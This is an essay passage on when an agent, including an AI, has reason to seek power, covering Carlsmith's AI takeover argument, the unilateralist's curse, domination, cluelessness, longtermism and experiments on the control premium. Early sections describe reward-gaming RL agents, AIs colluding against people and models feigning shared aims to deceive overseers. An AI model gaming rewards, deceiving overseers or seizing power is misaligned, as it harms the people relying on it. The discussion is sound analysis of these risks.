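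Carlsmith doesn't assume that any single AI will get so far ahead. Other AI systems nearly as capable would probably exist by then, and people could use them to guard against the leading one. But several AIs could cooperate against the people relying on them, or go rogue separately. He thinks that, by default, humanity will end up keeping its power only if its efforts to restrict AI systems succeed or the systems choose not to take it. That claim is about what such agents could do, and whether they would have reason to do it still depends on the quantities in the table.

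### Evidence from AI systems

Nobody can work out by reasoning alone how strong an AI agent's scruples will be. Thorstad reviews several cases in which training produced behavior that the designers didn't want. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on its end instead. A third learned to chop trees quickly where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forest when it was placed in new surroundings.

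The case closest to power-seeking is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys are a resource, and the agent had not been asked to hoard them. But hoarded keys are useless to an agent that doesn't open chests, so it was not pursuing power as a means to its goal. Thorstad describes the agent as having developed a further goal of collecting keys. That goal might give it a reason to collect them on a desire-based view, but not on a value-based view. An agent that hoarded money or access to computers might also need them for something, want them for their own sake, or be repeating a habit from training. All of these could be dangerous, but only the first would support Bostrom's explanation.

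Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophic ones, because language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

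The answer is some evidence that a model can recognise the moral objection without anyone spelling it out, which counts against Russell's story if the machine in it errs because it fails to understand. But it is weak evidence of what an agent would do, because a model gives up nothing by refusing an imaginary crime, and most people who later embezzle would have said beforehand that they never would. Thorstad mentions the worry that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. This worry applies to his own test, since an honest system and a deceptive one would both refuse. One of Southan's critics adds that training might even favour a system that only pretends to share our aims, if pretending is easier to learn than sharing them.

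An agent's behaviour on a long task, with real tools and a chance to take more than it was given, is better evidence than a chatbot's answers in an interview. Even so, that behaviour may not show what reasons the agent has. An agent that takes access it was never given may be gathering power for later, or may only be trying to finish its current task. An agent that leaves power alone may have had a good reason to take it, given its own goals, but never thought of it.

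## Whether the ability to do good justifies taking power

An agent's own goals can give it a reason to seek power even when everyone else would be better off if it failed. People who take power usually also claim that they are entitled to it because they can do a great deal of good with it. This claim is plausible when Ines forces a door to reach the stopcock, but harder to accept from a general whose tanks surround the parliament.

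### The case for taking it

Suppose nobody has offered Marit the vaccination post, but she could get it by campaigning. The minister is about to appoint a man who will sell much of the vaccine to private clinics. Marit would protect 10,000 children and he would protect 2,000. Assuming she can foresee this, she has a reason to campaign, because she would protect 8,000 more children and a reason to pursue an end is normally a reason to take the means to it. If she would sacrifice little by campaigning, she may even have a duty to do it.

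In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's 1930 translation), Socrates argues that a true ruler works for the benefit of the ruled, so nobody would accept the burden of ruling without pay. Good people would be ashamed to rule for money or honour. They do it to avoid the penalty for refusing, which is being governed by someone worse. They take office as a necessary evil when they cannot hand it to anyone better or equally good. In a city of good people, Socrates says, everyone would compete to avoid office as eagerly as people now compete to get it.

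Like Marit's reason to leave her village, this reason disappears if someone else would do the job equally well. Plato's version also supports accepting office more clearly than seeking it, since Socrates says that people think it disgraceful to seek office before they are compelled to. In his notes, Shorey quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that a good despot would hardly accept the role except "as a refuge from intolerable evils". But Marit's reluctance doesn't help the children if they will die while she waits to be compelled. A defender of taking power can therefore accept Plato's comparison without sharing his distaste for ambition.

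The political philosopher David Estlund, a critic of rule by experts, also states the case for it. If some people know what we ought to do together, that is a strong reason to give them the power to make sure we do it. But two rivals can each sincerely believe that the other is the worse choice. Estlund begins the first chapter of his book on democracy with another remark of Mill's, that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but that it is hard to tell which one is wiser.

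### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that even if we could find out who is wiser, that person would still not be entitled to rule. He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them, and distinguishes it from brute power, which people can use rightly or wrongly. A doctor knows much more than her patient about his appendix, but her right to remove it comes mainly from his consent. Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

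In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers the premise that whoever knows best what should be done may make and enforce laws. This would make the inference from expertise to authority valid. Whether Catholics had a right to rule would then depend only on whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were. Estlund thinks the argument is no better if we replace the Catholics with economists.

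He himself thinks expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. "Reasonable" views include many mistaken ones but exclude crazy and vicious ones, such as the view that one race should rule the others. He conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whose criticism of voters had started the exchange, was not persuaded. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he says "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He thinks many of the public's economic views are unreasonable, unless "reasonable" just means popular. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he points out that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists stops the majority from imposing a tariff, it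 protects consumers from people who don't know better.

In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agrees that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate, but he denies that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss. He also doesn't think that fairness is enough to justify majority rule, because tossing a coin would be just as fair. In his book, Estlund argues that democratic laws have authority because the procedure behind them does better than chance and all reasonable people could accept it. He compares it to a jury trial, after which a jailer who is privately certain that a convict is innocent may not simply open the cell, even if he is right.

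Caplan has found a real gap, because Estlund leaves the question of what counts as reasonable for later work. But even if the public is badly confused about trade, trade laws also settle moral questions, such as how much to protect workers whom trade would ruin. Estlund suggests that highly educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement. Caplan's research controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund worries about traits nobody has yet thought to control for.

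Estlund's theory does allow for authority in an emergency. He imagines asking you to help clean his garage under his direction. If refusing would be wrong, perhaps because he has helped you a lot lately, he thinks you are under his authority whether or not you agree. Suppose the water in Ines's house is rising and she tells the neighbours where to stand in a bucket chain. If refusing would be wrong, they ought to follow her directions, and her knowledge of the house is part of what makes refusing wrong. But her authority extends only to the bucket chain. Estlund adds that authority over the garage would not let him force you to help, and that you may not take someone's car just because they were wrong to refuse to lend it.

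### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to some kinds of power even if their holders never misuse them. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he imagines a person who finds every door open, but only because a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will allows it. The Romans thought a slave was unfree in the same way even if his master was kind. Pettit sees a modern parallel in employers who can dismiss anyone they like, including those who would rather not have this power.

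Pettit calls this relation domination. One person dominates another in a choice if he can interfere with it more or less as he pleases, by removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving the other about it. So a benefactor who takes uncontrolled power over people gives them a ground for complaint however well she treats them, though the good she does may outweigh it.

Only some powers of this kind are serious. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), people undoubtedly have a complaint when domination affects their basic liberties, such as speaking freely, moving house or making contracts. They have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ines has enough protection from a neighbour who can only sulk at her, but not from a landlord who could evict her for her opinions.

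Pettit thinks people need a state strong enough to protect them from each other, provided that they control it. Thomas Simpson illustrates such control with a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only on a day's notice. She can keep him from his whisky, but on his terms, so she doesn't dominate him. Ines could likewise keep the boiler key if her neighbours could easily take it back. She could still heat the house, but they would no longer depend on her goodwill. Pettit's objection is therefore strongest against a benefactor who refuses such checks because they would slow her down.

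*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) argues that this standard is impossible to meet. Simpson imagines three kind masters, any two of whom could together interfere with a slave, though none could do so alone. He thinks the slave is still dominated, because only the masters' kindness protects him. By the same reasoning, everyone is dominated. In an Indian village that has wholeheartedly given up caste prejudice, a Dalit (a member of the lowest group in the caste system) can draw water without fear, but only the other villagers' convictions stop them from combining to attack him. People could combine against even a king or a general. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. If he is right, a master's kindness may matter after all.

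One reply is that a person dominates another only if his own decision would be enough to overpower them, with everyone else's decisions held fixed. No single villager could overpower the Dalit, so on this view nobody dominates him. Simpson rejects this reply. But even if he is right, it matters how many people would have to turn cruel. Suppose each of the three masters has an independent 5% chance of turning cruel. The chance that at least two of them do is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a slave with one all-powerful master. Cruelty can spread from one person to another, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, people who care only about safety, not about domination as such, have a reason to prefer that nobody holds such power alone.

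Niko Kolodny's rival theory is less demanding of people who hold power reluctantly. He objects to subordination, which on Pettit's reading requires that the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, or that the weaker party submits to it. A powerful person could therefore avoid subordinating others by refusing to use or welcome her power, as long as they didn't defer to her. Pettit replies that people can discover after the fact that they were in someone's power. A tenant who learns that her landlord could have read her letters all year has grounds to object, even if he never read them and she never felt inferior.

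### Steering the whole future

Some people hope to do good on a scale that no existing office allows. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith examines the wish to make the whole future go according to one's own values. He responds to writers on AI risk, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that an AI will take over the universe and fill it with something worthless.

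In a lecture on the series, Carlsmith explains how distrust can lead to this wish. On this view, nature is indifferent to what is good. Intelligent agents can't be relied on to be good either, because agents that start with different values may still disagree however clever they become. In a competition, those who give up some goodness for more power are more likely to win. Most ways of arranging matter are neither good nor bad, so whatever nobody steers will probably turn out worthless. If all this is true, a good future needs someone with your values in charge, and you fit that description better than anyone else.

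Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also gives people reason to oppose each other. You and your mother may agree about nearly everything you can affect. But if each of you could rearrange every atom in the universe, you might want very different results, so each of you would have a reason to keep the other from getting that power. He calls the thought about arrangements of matter a hazy intuition and "not at all an airtight argument". The intuition also gives no reason to favour the person doing the steering. Someone who distrusts nature and other minds has the same grounds for distrusting her own mind, which is also a product of nature.

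Carlsmith does not think that wanting power is always wrong. In an essay on how the wish for control goes wrong, he says people have used power to cure diseases and defeat the Nazis. He also distinguishes trying to become a dictator from accepting power that comes legitimately and raises no ethical problems. Many people who would accept power offered this way would never seek it.

But he thinks there are good reasons to be suspicious of people who seek power. Many of them want status or money for its own sake. People who set out to plan an economy, design a perfect city or fix a partner have often found they understood less than they thought. Societies have learned from such failures, and from Stalin, to value individual rights, checks on government and a variety of ways of life. We can easily forget these lessons if we think of agents only as sets of values competing for power. On that view,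 the only thing wrong with a tyrant is that his values differ from ours, and he could say the same about us.

Someone who wanted to rule the universe might reply that planners failed through ignorance, which a sufficiently intelligent agent could overcome. In a version of this argument that Carlsmith considers, you might normally want Lincoln to be president instead of you because he is wiser. But if you could both become as wise as you liked, only your values would differ, and you would probably trust your own. This argument addresses incompetence but not Estlund's or Pettit's objection, because even a perfectly wise ruler would need a justification for her authority, and everyone would still live at her discretion.

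The question is hardest when leaving power dispersed would itself be disastrous. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that competition will gradually destroy everything people value unless someone puts a "gardener" in charge of the whole universe, although he knows that central control risks producing another Stalin. Carlsmith does not try to settle how much of that risk different threats would justify. But preventing a disaster often requires much less control than planning everything that comes afterwards, as a gardener would. People who deflect an asteroid, for example, leave their descendants free to live as they like.

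### When several agents can act

Suppose ten laboratories could each release a genetically altered mosquito to wipe out malaria, and that the release would do more harm than good. All ten want only to do good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. If one laboratory makes this mistake and releases the mosquito, the harm occurs even if the other nine decide against it.

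Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If n agents judge independently and each has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the results are:

| Agents able to act | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that someone acts |
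|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

When any one of many agents can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. This is a problem even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and brought them in. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

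The probability p that an agent thinks the act good is lower when the act is more harmful. Bostrom and colleagues treat each agent's estimate as the true value of the act plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of thinking the act good. With four such agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

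What should an agent conclude if it is still deciding whether to become able to act? We can extend the example by supposing that each agent also has a 90% chance of recognising a beneficial act as beneficial. One more agent then raises the chances by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Agents already able to act | Rise in the chance of a beneficial act | Rise in the chance of a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
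| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 6.6 |
| 9 | less than 0.000001 | 3.9 |

The agent may have a good case for gaining the capability if nobody else can act. But if four others already can, the agent would add almost nothing except risk, because one of them would almost certainly carry out a beneficial act anyway. These figures assume that laboratories make errors independently. Laboratories that rely on the same mistaken study will tend to go wrong together, so another laboratory would add less risk than the table indicates.

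The table also shows a limit of Plato's argument. The fear that someone worse will get a power is a reason to take it only if doing so keeps that person from having it. Marit would keep the other candidate out of the director's job by taking it herself, but a laboratory that learns how to alter mosquitoes doesn't stop a more reckless one from learning the same thing.

An agent that already has such a capability can change how it decides whether to use it. Under the "principle of conformity" that Bostrom and colleagues propose, agents acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if they all did so. They can first share evidence and, if they still disagree, each can ask how good the act is likely to be, assuming everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common,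 an agent should act whenever its estimate of the act's value is above 0 if no one else is able to act. With two such agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

Agents can also defer to a law or a vote. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would bring the risk from ten agents back to 10%. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act would exclude people who could have developed the capability but thought its use would be harmful, which would skew the vote towards enthusiasts. It might also encourage people to develop the capability just to get a vote. An agent deciding whether to develop the capability should therefore treat informed people's decisions not to develop it as evidence against using it.

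One objection is that much progress has come from people who acted against the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the paper's admission that history may not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They add that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse partly corrected for that deference. They also suggest that the public might have supported Ellsberg if given a vote.

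Ellsberg's leak also helped other people judge their government, whereas people cannot refuse a mosquito once it has been released. That difference doesn't justify every leak. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out and published how the hydrogen bomb functions, arguing that secrecy kept the public from scrutinising nuclear policy. Their article may have helped the public judge that policy, but they accepted that it might also help other countries build the bomb.

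### Using power and enlarging it

A person who already has power can't always avoid responsibility by not using it. Estlund finds it plausible that people are not responsible for failing to do what they cannot do, but he denies that being unlikely to do something is an excuse. You will almost certainly never dance like a chicken in front of your boss, though you easily could. If the pipes are about to burst and Ines has the key, she can prevent the damage by going downstairs, so she can't claim that she was unable to help, and her dislike of cold cellars doesn't excuse her.

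This doesn't mean that Marit must collect more keys. Her duty to act comes from her neighbours' need and her present ability to meet it without unreasonable sacrifice. If everyone had a duty to gain every ability that might prevent some harm, nobody could ever do enough. Some people do have a duty to become more capable because of a job they have accepted. A lifeguard who never learned to swim can't excuse himself by saying he was unable to reach a drowning child. If Marit becomes director, she will have to learn how to keep vaccines cold, but she won't have to take over the ministry of finance.

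Without such a role, an agent may still have a strong reason to increase its power if the need is great and nobody else can meet it. But the duty to help can also be a reason to obey. Estlund thinks everyone ought to help provide public justice, partly by committing to obey their local courts. A vigilante with better evidence than the jury has the same duty, so he should not start his own court. Likewise, someone who holds too much power may use it best by giving some of it away.

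The objections are also weaker against gaining skill than against gaining power over people. If Marit learns to recognise measles earlier, she can save lives without commanding anyone, and her patients remain free to see another doctor. Estlund's question about what makes someone the boss doesn't arise, and neither does Pettit's objection to domination. So if she could do as much good by learning something as by gaining the power to give orders, she has a reason to prefer learning.

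Learning is not always innocent. Someone who knows how to make an altered mosquito has no authority over anyone but may be able to affect everyone. Knowledge can also turn a harmless position into power over others. Pettit holds that people who don't know they have the means to interfere with others can't yet interfere, and therefore don't dominate them. Suppose Ines discovers that a tap in her kitchen shuts off the water to the whole house. Her neighbours now depend on her goodwill, although she has done nothing wrong and can't forget what she knows. She can, however, tell them about the tap and let them fit one of their own.

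## Influence without foresight

Ines can warn her neighbours about the tap because she knows what it does. She knows almost nothing about the distant effects of her other acts, and those effects may be enormous. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The stop slightly changes when both of them reach each place for the rest of the day, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. The helper has then partly caused everything this child does that the other would not have done. Those acts affect who is born later, and the number of people who exist because of the helper's stop probably grows with each generation.

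People can therefore have vast causal influence without a star-steering machine, but they lack control over it because they can't tell which way the effects will go.

Some philosophers have hoped that distant effects hardly matter. J. J. C. Smart compared them to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which soon fade to nothing. Greaves replies that a whole human life is too large an effect to fade like that. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects cancel out, but they probably don't. If you toss a coin 10,000 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, you will end up on average about 80 steps from where you began. After a million tosses, the average is about 800. Similarly, adding more effects tends to take their total further from zero, and the benefit of one safe crossing is small in comparison. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that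 helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

### Lenman's argument

James Lenman turned this ignorance into an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The outline below combines the premises in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* with the conclusion in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an online essay that borrows Lenman's title in order to answer him:

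1. Acts that affect who is born usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most serious acts are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones help to cause such acts.
3. So the consequences we can foresee are a drop in the ocean.
4. So we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us.
5. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide us, so consequentialism is not adequate.

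The problem also affects non-consequentialists because, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. People who want power in order to do good rely on consequences too. Accounts that count unforeseen good toward a life's meaning would make the meaning of most lives depend largely on accidents.

The online essay replies that something can matter even if we cannot keep track of it. If one of two sealed bottles holds an antidote, it matters which one the patient drinks, even if nobody can tell them apart. The essay also denies that hidden stakes undermine ordinary judgements about which act is best in expectation, a reply Greaves defends in detail.

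### When unknown effects cancel

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent should think each one is. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on leads to one. If the agent gives the two stories equal probability, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value, even though the acts' actual effects don't cancel.

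Lenman objects that this relies on the false principle that we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The principle gives a probability of 1/2 that the book is red if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you divide them into the ten colours you can name.

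Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle leads to contradictions, and that nobody knows exactly how to restrict it. She thinks some restricted version must be true, because we rely on one when we expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, as do statisticians when they interpret medical trials. This seems right in the case of the old lady, since anyone who was 90% sure that helping her, rather than walking on, would produce the dictator would need a reason for that confidence.

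Now suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1. Compared with doing nothing, it will also make the distant future either 1,000 better or 1,000 worse, and for all the agent can tell the chances are equal. The expected value is

1 + (0.5 × 1,000) − (0.5 × 1,000) = 1

The act will turn out to be worth either 1,001 or −999, so the agent has a huge influence on the outcome. But the agent controls only the foreseeable part of it. The agent can choose to produce the benefit of 1, but can't choose whether the good or the bad future follows.

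Suppose the agent could acquire a capability that made the distant effects ten times as large without changing the foreseeable benefit. The act would then be worth 10,001 or −9,999, but its expected value would still be 1. An agent that wants to do good has no reason to acquire this capability, even though it would increase the agent's influence.

### When they don't

The example depends on exact symmetry, as small changes in the probabilities show:

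| Chance of +1,000 | Chance of −1,000 | Expected value of the act |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 49.95% | 50.05% | 0 |
| 49.9% | 50.1% | −1 |

A shift of 0.05 percentage points is enough to cancel the foreseeable benefit. So if the agent has any reason to think the act tends to make the distant future better or worse, that reason may outweigh everything the agent can foresee.

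Greaves thinks we often have such reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She calls these cases complex, in contrast to simple ones like that of the old lady. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets to protect children from malaria. Estimates of its benefits count the young children it saves. But saving them also affects population size, both because they may have children of their own and because parents tend to change how many children they have when fewer die. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Some critics also worry that foreign-funded health care weakens the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no grounds to assume that they balance.

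Marit faces the same difficulty with the vaccines. She can foresee that 8,000 more children will be protected if she gets the post, but she can't foresee whether the later effects will be good overall.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), from the same journal, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. Even helping an old lady might encourage onlookers to be kind, which would be a systematic effect and not just a change in who meets whom.

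One view is that an agent in a complex case should settle on a probability and go by the expected value. Another is that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If the chance of +1,000 is between 40% and 60%, the expected value of the act is between −199 and 201. Under a permissive rule, the agent may choose any option that isn't worse than some alternative at every probability in the range, so it may act or refrain. Under a strict rule, it may choose only an option that is at least as good as every alternative at every probability in the range, so both choices are wrong.

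Greaves finds neither rule satisfying. Both give the two options the same status, which would put the agent in the position of Buridan's ass, stuck between two equally good piles of hay, where most of us would simply pick one. She tentatively prefers a view on which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible, because this would explain why people find such decisions so uncomfortable.

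She also points out that choosing a degree, having a child or giving up caffeine can have the same structure, and few people are paralysed by those choices. So I doubt that complex cluelessness should make Marit ignore 8,000 children. Refusing the post would also have unknown distant effects, so it isn't a safe option. But the amount of the future Marit would affect doesn't strengthen her case. If the range runs from −199 to 201, an agent with ten times the power faces a range from −1,990 to 2,010, which gives her no clearer reason to act.

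### The longtermist case

Longtermists think that some distant effects are predictable enough to act on. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammalian species. The Earth may remain habitable for a billion years. Thornley writes in *Summary*, an outline of their paper, that they defend strong longtermism as a claim both about which acts have the most value and about what we should do. On this view, the most important feature of our present acts is their impact on the far future.

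Influencing the far future doesn't require forecasting it in detail. As *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains, most of the interventions that Greaves and MacAskill discuss steer the world towards or away from states that tend to last a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Nobody knows what people will be doing in 50,000 years, but we can be sure that there won't be any people then if everyone dies this century.

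Such effects don't cancel in expectation, unlike those in the old lady example. A programme that detects new diseases early makes extinction less likely, and there is no equally plausible story in which not having the programme would do so. An agent that could run this programme would have some control over the far future, but only over one feature of it, and perhaps only by shifting a probability very slightly.

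### How long an effect lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks how far into the future such control reaches. In his model, an agent tries to put the world into a better state and hopes it will stay there. Suppose a campaigner persuades her country to ban flogging. A later government might bring flogging back, or, if she had failed, someone else might have won the ban twenty years later. Either event would end the difference she made, so her difference lasts only if the ban survives and the country would have stayed without one had she failed.

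If *r* is the yearly rate of events that would end the difference, the chance that it still exists after *t* years is e^(−rt), and it lasts 1/r years on average. Suppose the campaigner has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, and success would be worth 1 unit a year for as long as it made a difference:

| Yearly rate of being undone | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected value of trying |
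|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | about 0.005% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | about 37% | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | about 90% | 1 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | about 99% | 10 |

The campaign would be better than a local act certain to be worth 1 unit only if the yearly rate were below 0.01%. So how long the campaign's effect lasts may matter as much as her power to bring it about. Durability isn't enough either, since Tarsney notes that he could bury a corrosion-resistant object and be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years, but it would do nobody any good.

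His example compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would give people about 10,000 more years of healthy life. Research into preventing human extinction would, on his deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity then stays on Earth, the research is the better choice only if the yearly rate is below about 1.2 in 100 million. If humanity spreads to other stars, the amount of good at stake keeps growing, so a rate below about 1.35 in 10,000 is enough. More hopeful guesses about the effect of the money and the value of future life on Earth raise the Earth-only threshold to about 0.6% a year. These thresholds are so far apart that a donor can't use the model to choose between the two options without much better evidence about the rate.

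Uncertainty about the rate tends to favour the distant option. Suppose the campaigner is 99% sure that the rate is 1% and gives only a 1% chance to its being 0.001%. The average duration is then

(0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 100,000) = 1,099 years

More than nine-tenths of this total comes from the possibility she thinks very unlikely. Tarsney finds the same pattern on a much larger scale. Small probabilities of fast space travel, very stable civilisations and huge future populations give extinction research a far higher expected value than public health. But this advantage may depend on assumptions whose joint probability is one in a billion billion or less. He sees this as a reason for unease, since many people doubt that we should base our decisions on such tiny probabilities. An agent that does so could justify almost any bid for power by imagining a large enough future in which the power might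 help.

### What later critics add

The dispute remains open. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by both supporters and critics, covers how much we can predict and control the far future as one of its four main topics.

Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be largely or completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value. If so, preventing extinction resembles the act worth +1,000 or −1,000, because the agent can predict that the effect will last but not whether it will be good. Tarsney considers a similar worry, that civilisations might drift between good and bad conditions, and replies that the good and bad periods would be very unlikely to balance almost exactly. This is a good answer to someone who claims that the future's expected value is zero, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether that value is positive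 or negative.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines a different assumption, that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or worth some particular very large amount. The paper suggests that this assumption, if true, is the main defence of concentrating on existential risk. If it is false, an agent might also do lasting good by improving a future that was going to happen anyway. That would give the agent more uses for power, but a change in laws or values is often easier to reverse than extinction. Tarsney thinks such a change is also more likely to come about later without the agent's help.

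Even a successful longtermist argument might not apply to most choices. Greaves and Tarsney observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case concerns only a few risks and a few choices. That case could give an agent a strong reason to acquire the means of detecting pandemics without giving it any reason to acquire power in general.

### More power or more foresight

Tarsney thinks lack of foresight is a much more plausible explanation than lack of power for what keeps us from improving the far future. He imagines someone with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective chance of every result of everything she might do. She could write a book telling key people how to put civilisation on a better course, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them she was worth listening to. She would start with no more money or authority than anyone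 else, but would soon have enormous power.

Real forecasts are much worse than hers, but a poor one can still be valuable. Return to the act with a foreseeable benefit of 1 and equal chances of +1,000 and −1,000. Suppose a forecast predicts which it will be, and the agent acts only when the forecast is favourable. A second agent has ten times the power, so its foreseeable benefit and distant effects are both ten times as large. Their expected results are:

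| Accuracy of the forecast | Ordinary power | Ten times the power |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1 | 10 |
| Right 51% of the time | 10.5 | 105 |
| Right 60% of the time | 100.5 | 1,005 |
| Always right | 500.5 | 5,005 |

A forecast only slightly better than a coin toss is worth about as much to the first agent as a tenfold increase in power, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth about ten times as much as that. Extra power becomes far more valuable once the agent has either forecast. An agent that cares about distant effects but can't tell which way they will go should therefore usually seek foresight before power.

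There are exceptions. If Marit wants the post because of the children she can foresee protecting, she needs the power rather than better predictions about the twenty-fifth century. An agent may also have to act before it can learn more, as when an asteroid is approaching. And some foresight may be impossible to get. Tarsney cites research in which expert political forecasters sometimes did little better than chance, and he knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that we could use to check even a figure of 51%. It may be more realistic to learn which kinds of change tend to last than to predict what will happen.

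Greaves and MacAskill's suggestions include funding research into how to improve the far future and saving money for later opportunities. The second suggestion gives an agent a reason to gain power before it knows how to use it. But this reason holds only if the agent expects to learn something useful and expects the money to remain with someone who shares its aims. The chance each year that the money will be lost or its holder's aims will change makes saving less valuable.

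Distant influence can therefore give an agent a reason to gain power if the agent has grounds to think it would improve the future, and if the effect would probably last and would not have happened anyway. The expected benefit must also exceed what the agent could achieve nearby. An agent that can move stars but can't predict where they will go meets none of these conditions, and has more reason to study their orbits than to build a stronger machine.

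## What studies of people show about wanting control

An agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions would often do better to study than to gain power, but many people seem to want power anyway. Hughes thinks we treat power as valuable in itself and feel small because we have so little of it. Kahane thinks most people don't crave power in this way, and that those who crave it want to control other people or have high status. Economists have tested part of this dispute by letting people pay to keep or gain the right to make a decision.

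### Control over one's own affairs

In an experiment reported in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether a payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. They also estimated how likely each of them was to be right. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about expected money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. For example, someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner a 65% chance gives up about 8% by betting on herself.

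Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the 56.4% figure is already based on the participants' own estimates. Overconfidence does explain part of a larger gap. According to an earlier draft of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves than people with accurate beliefs would have been if they wanted only money. A wish for control was the only possible explanation for 34% of that difference.

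People also hold on to decisions that affect someone else. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found that players who could hand a decision to a partner often kept it, even when handing it over would have earned both of them more. Fear of regret may account for some of this. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that people also valued the right to decide apart from what it earned them. But they acknowledged that their design could not show whether people wanted to affect the other player's earnings or to avoid being at that player's mercy.

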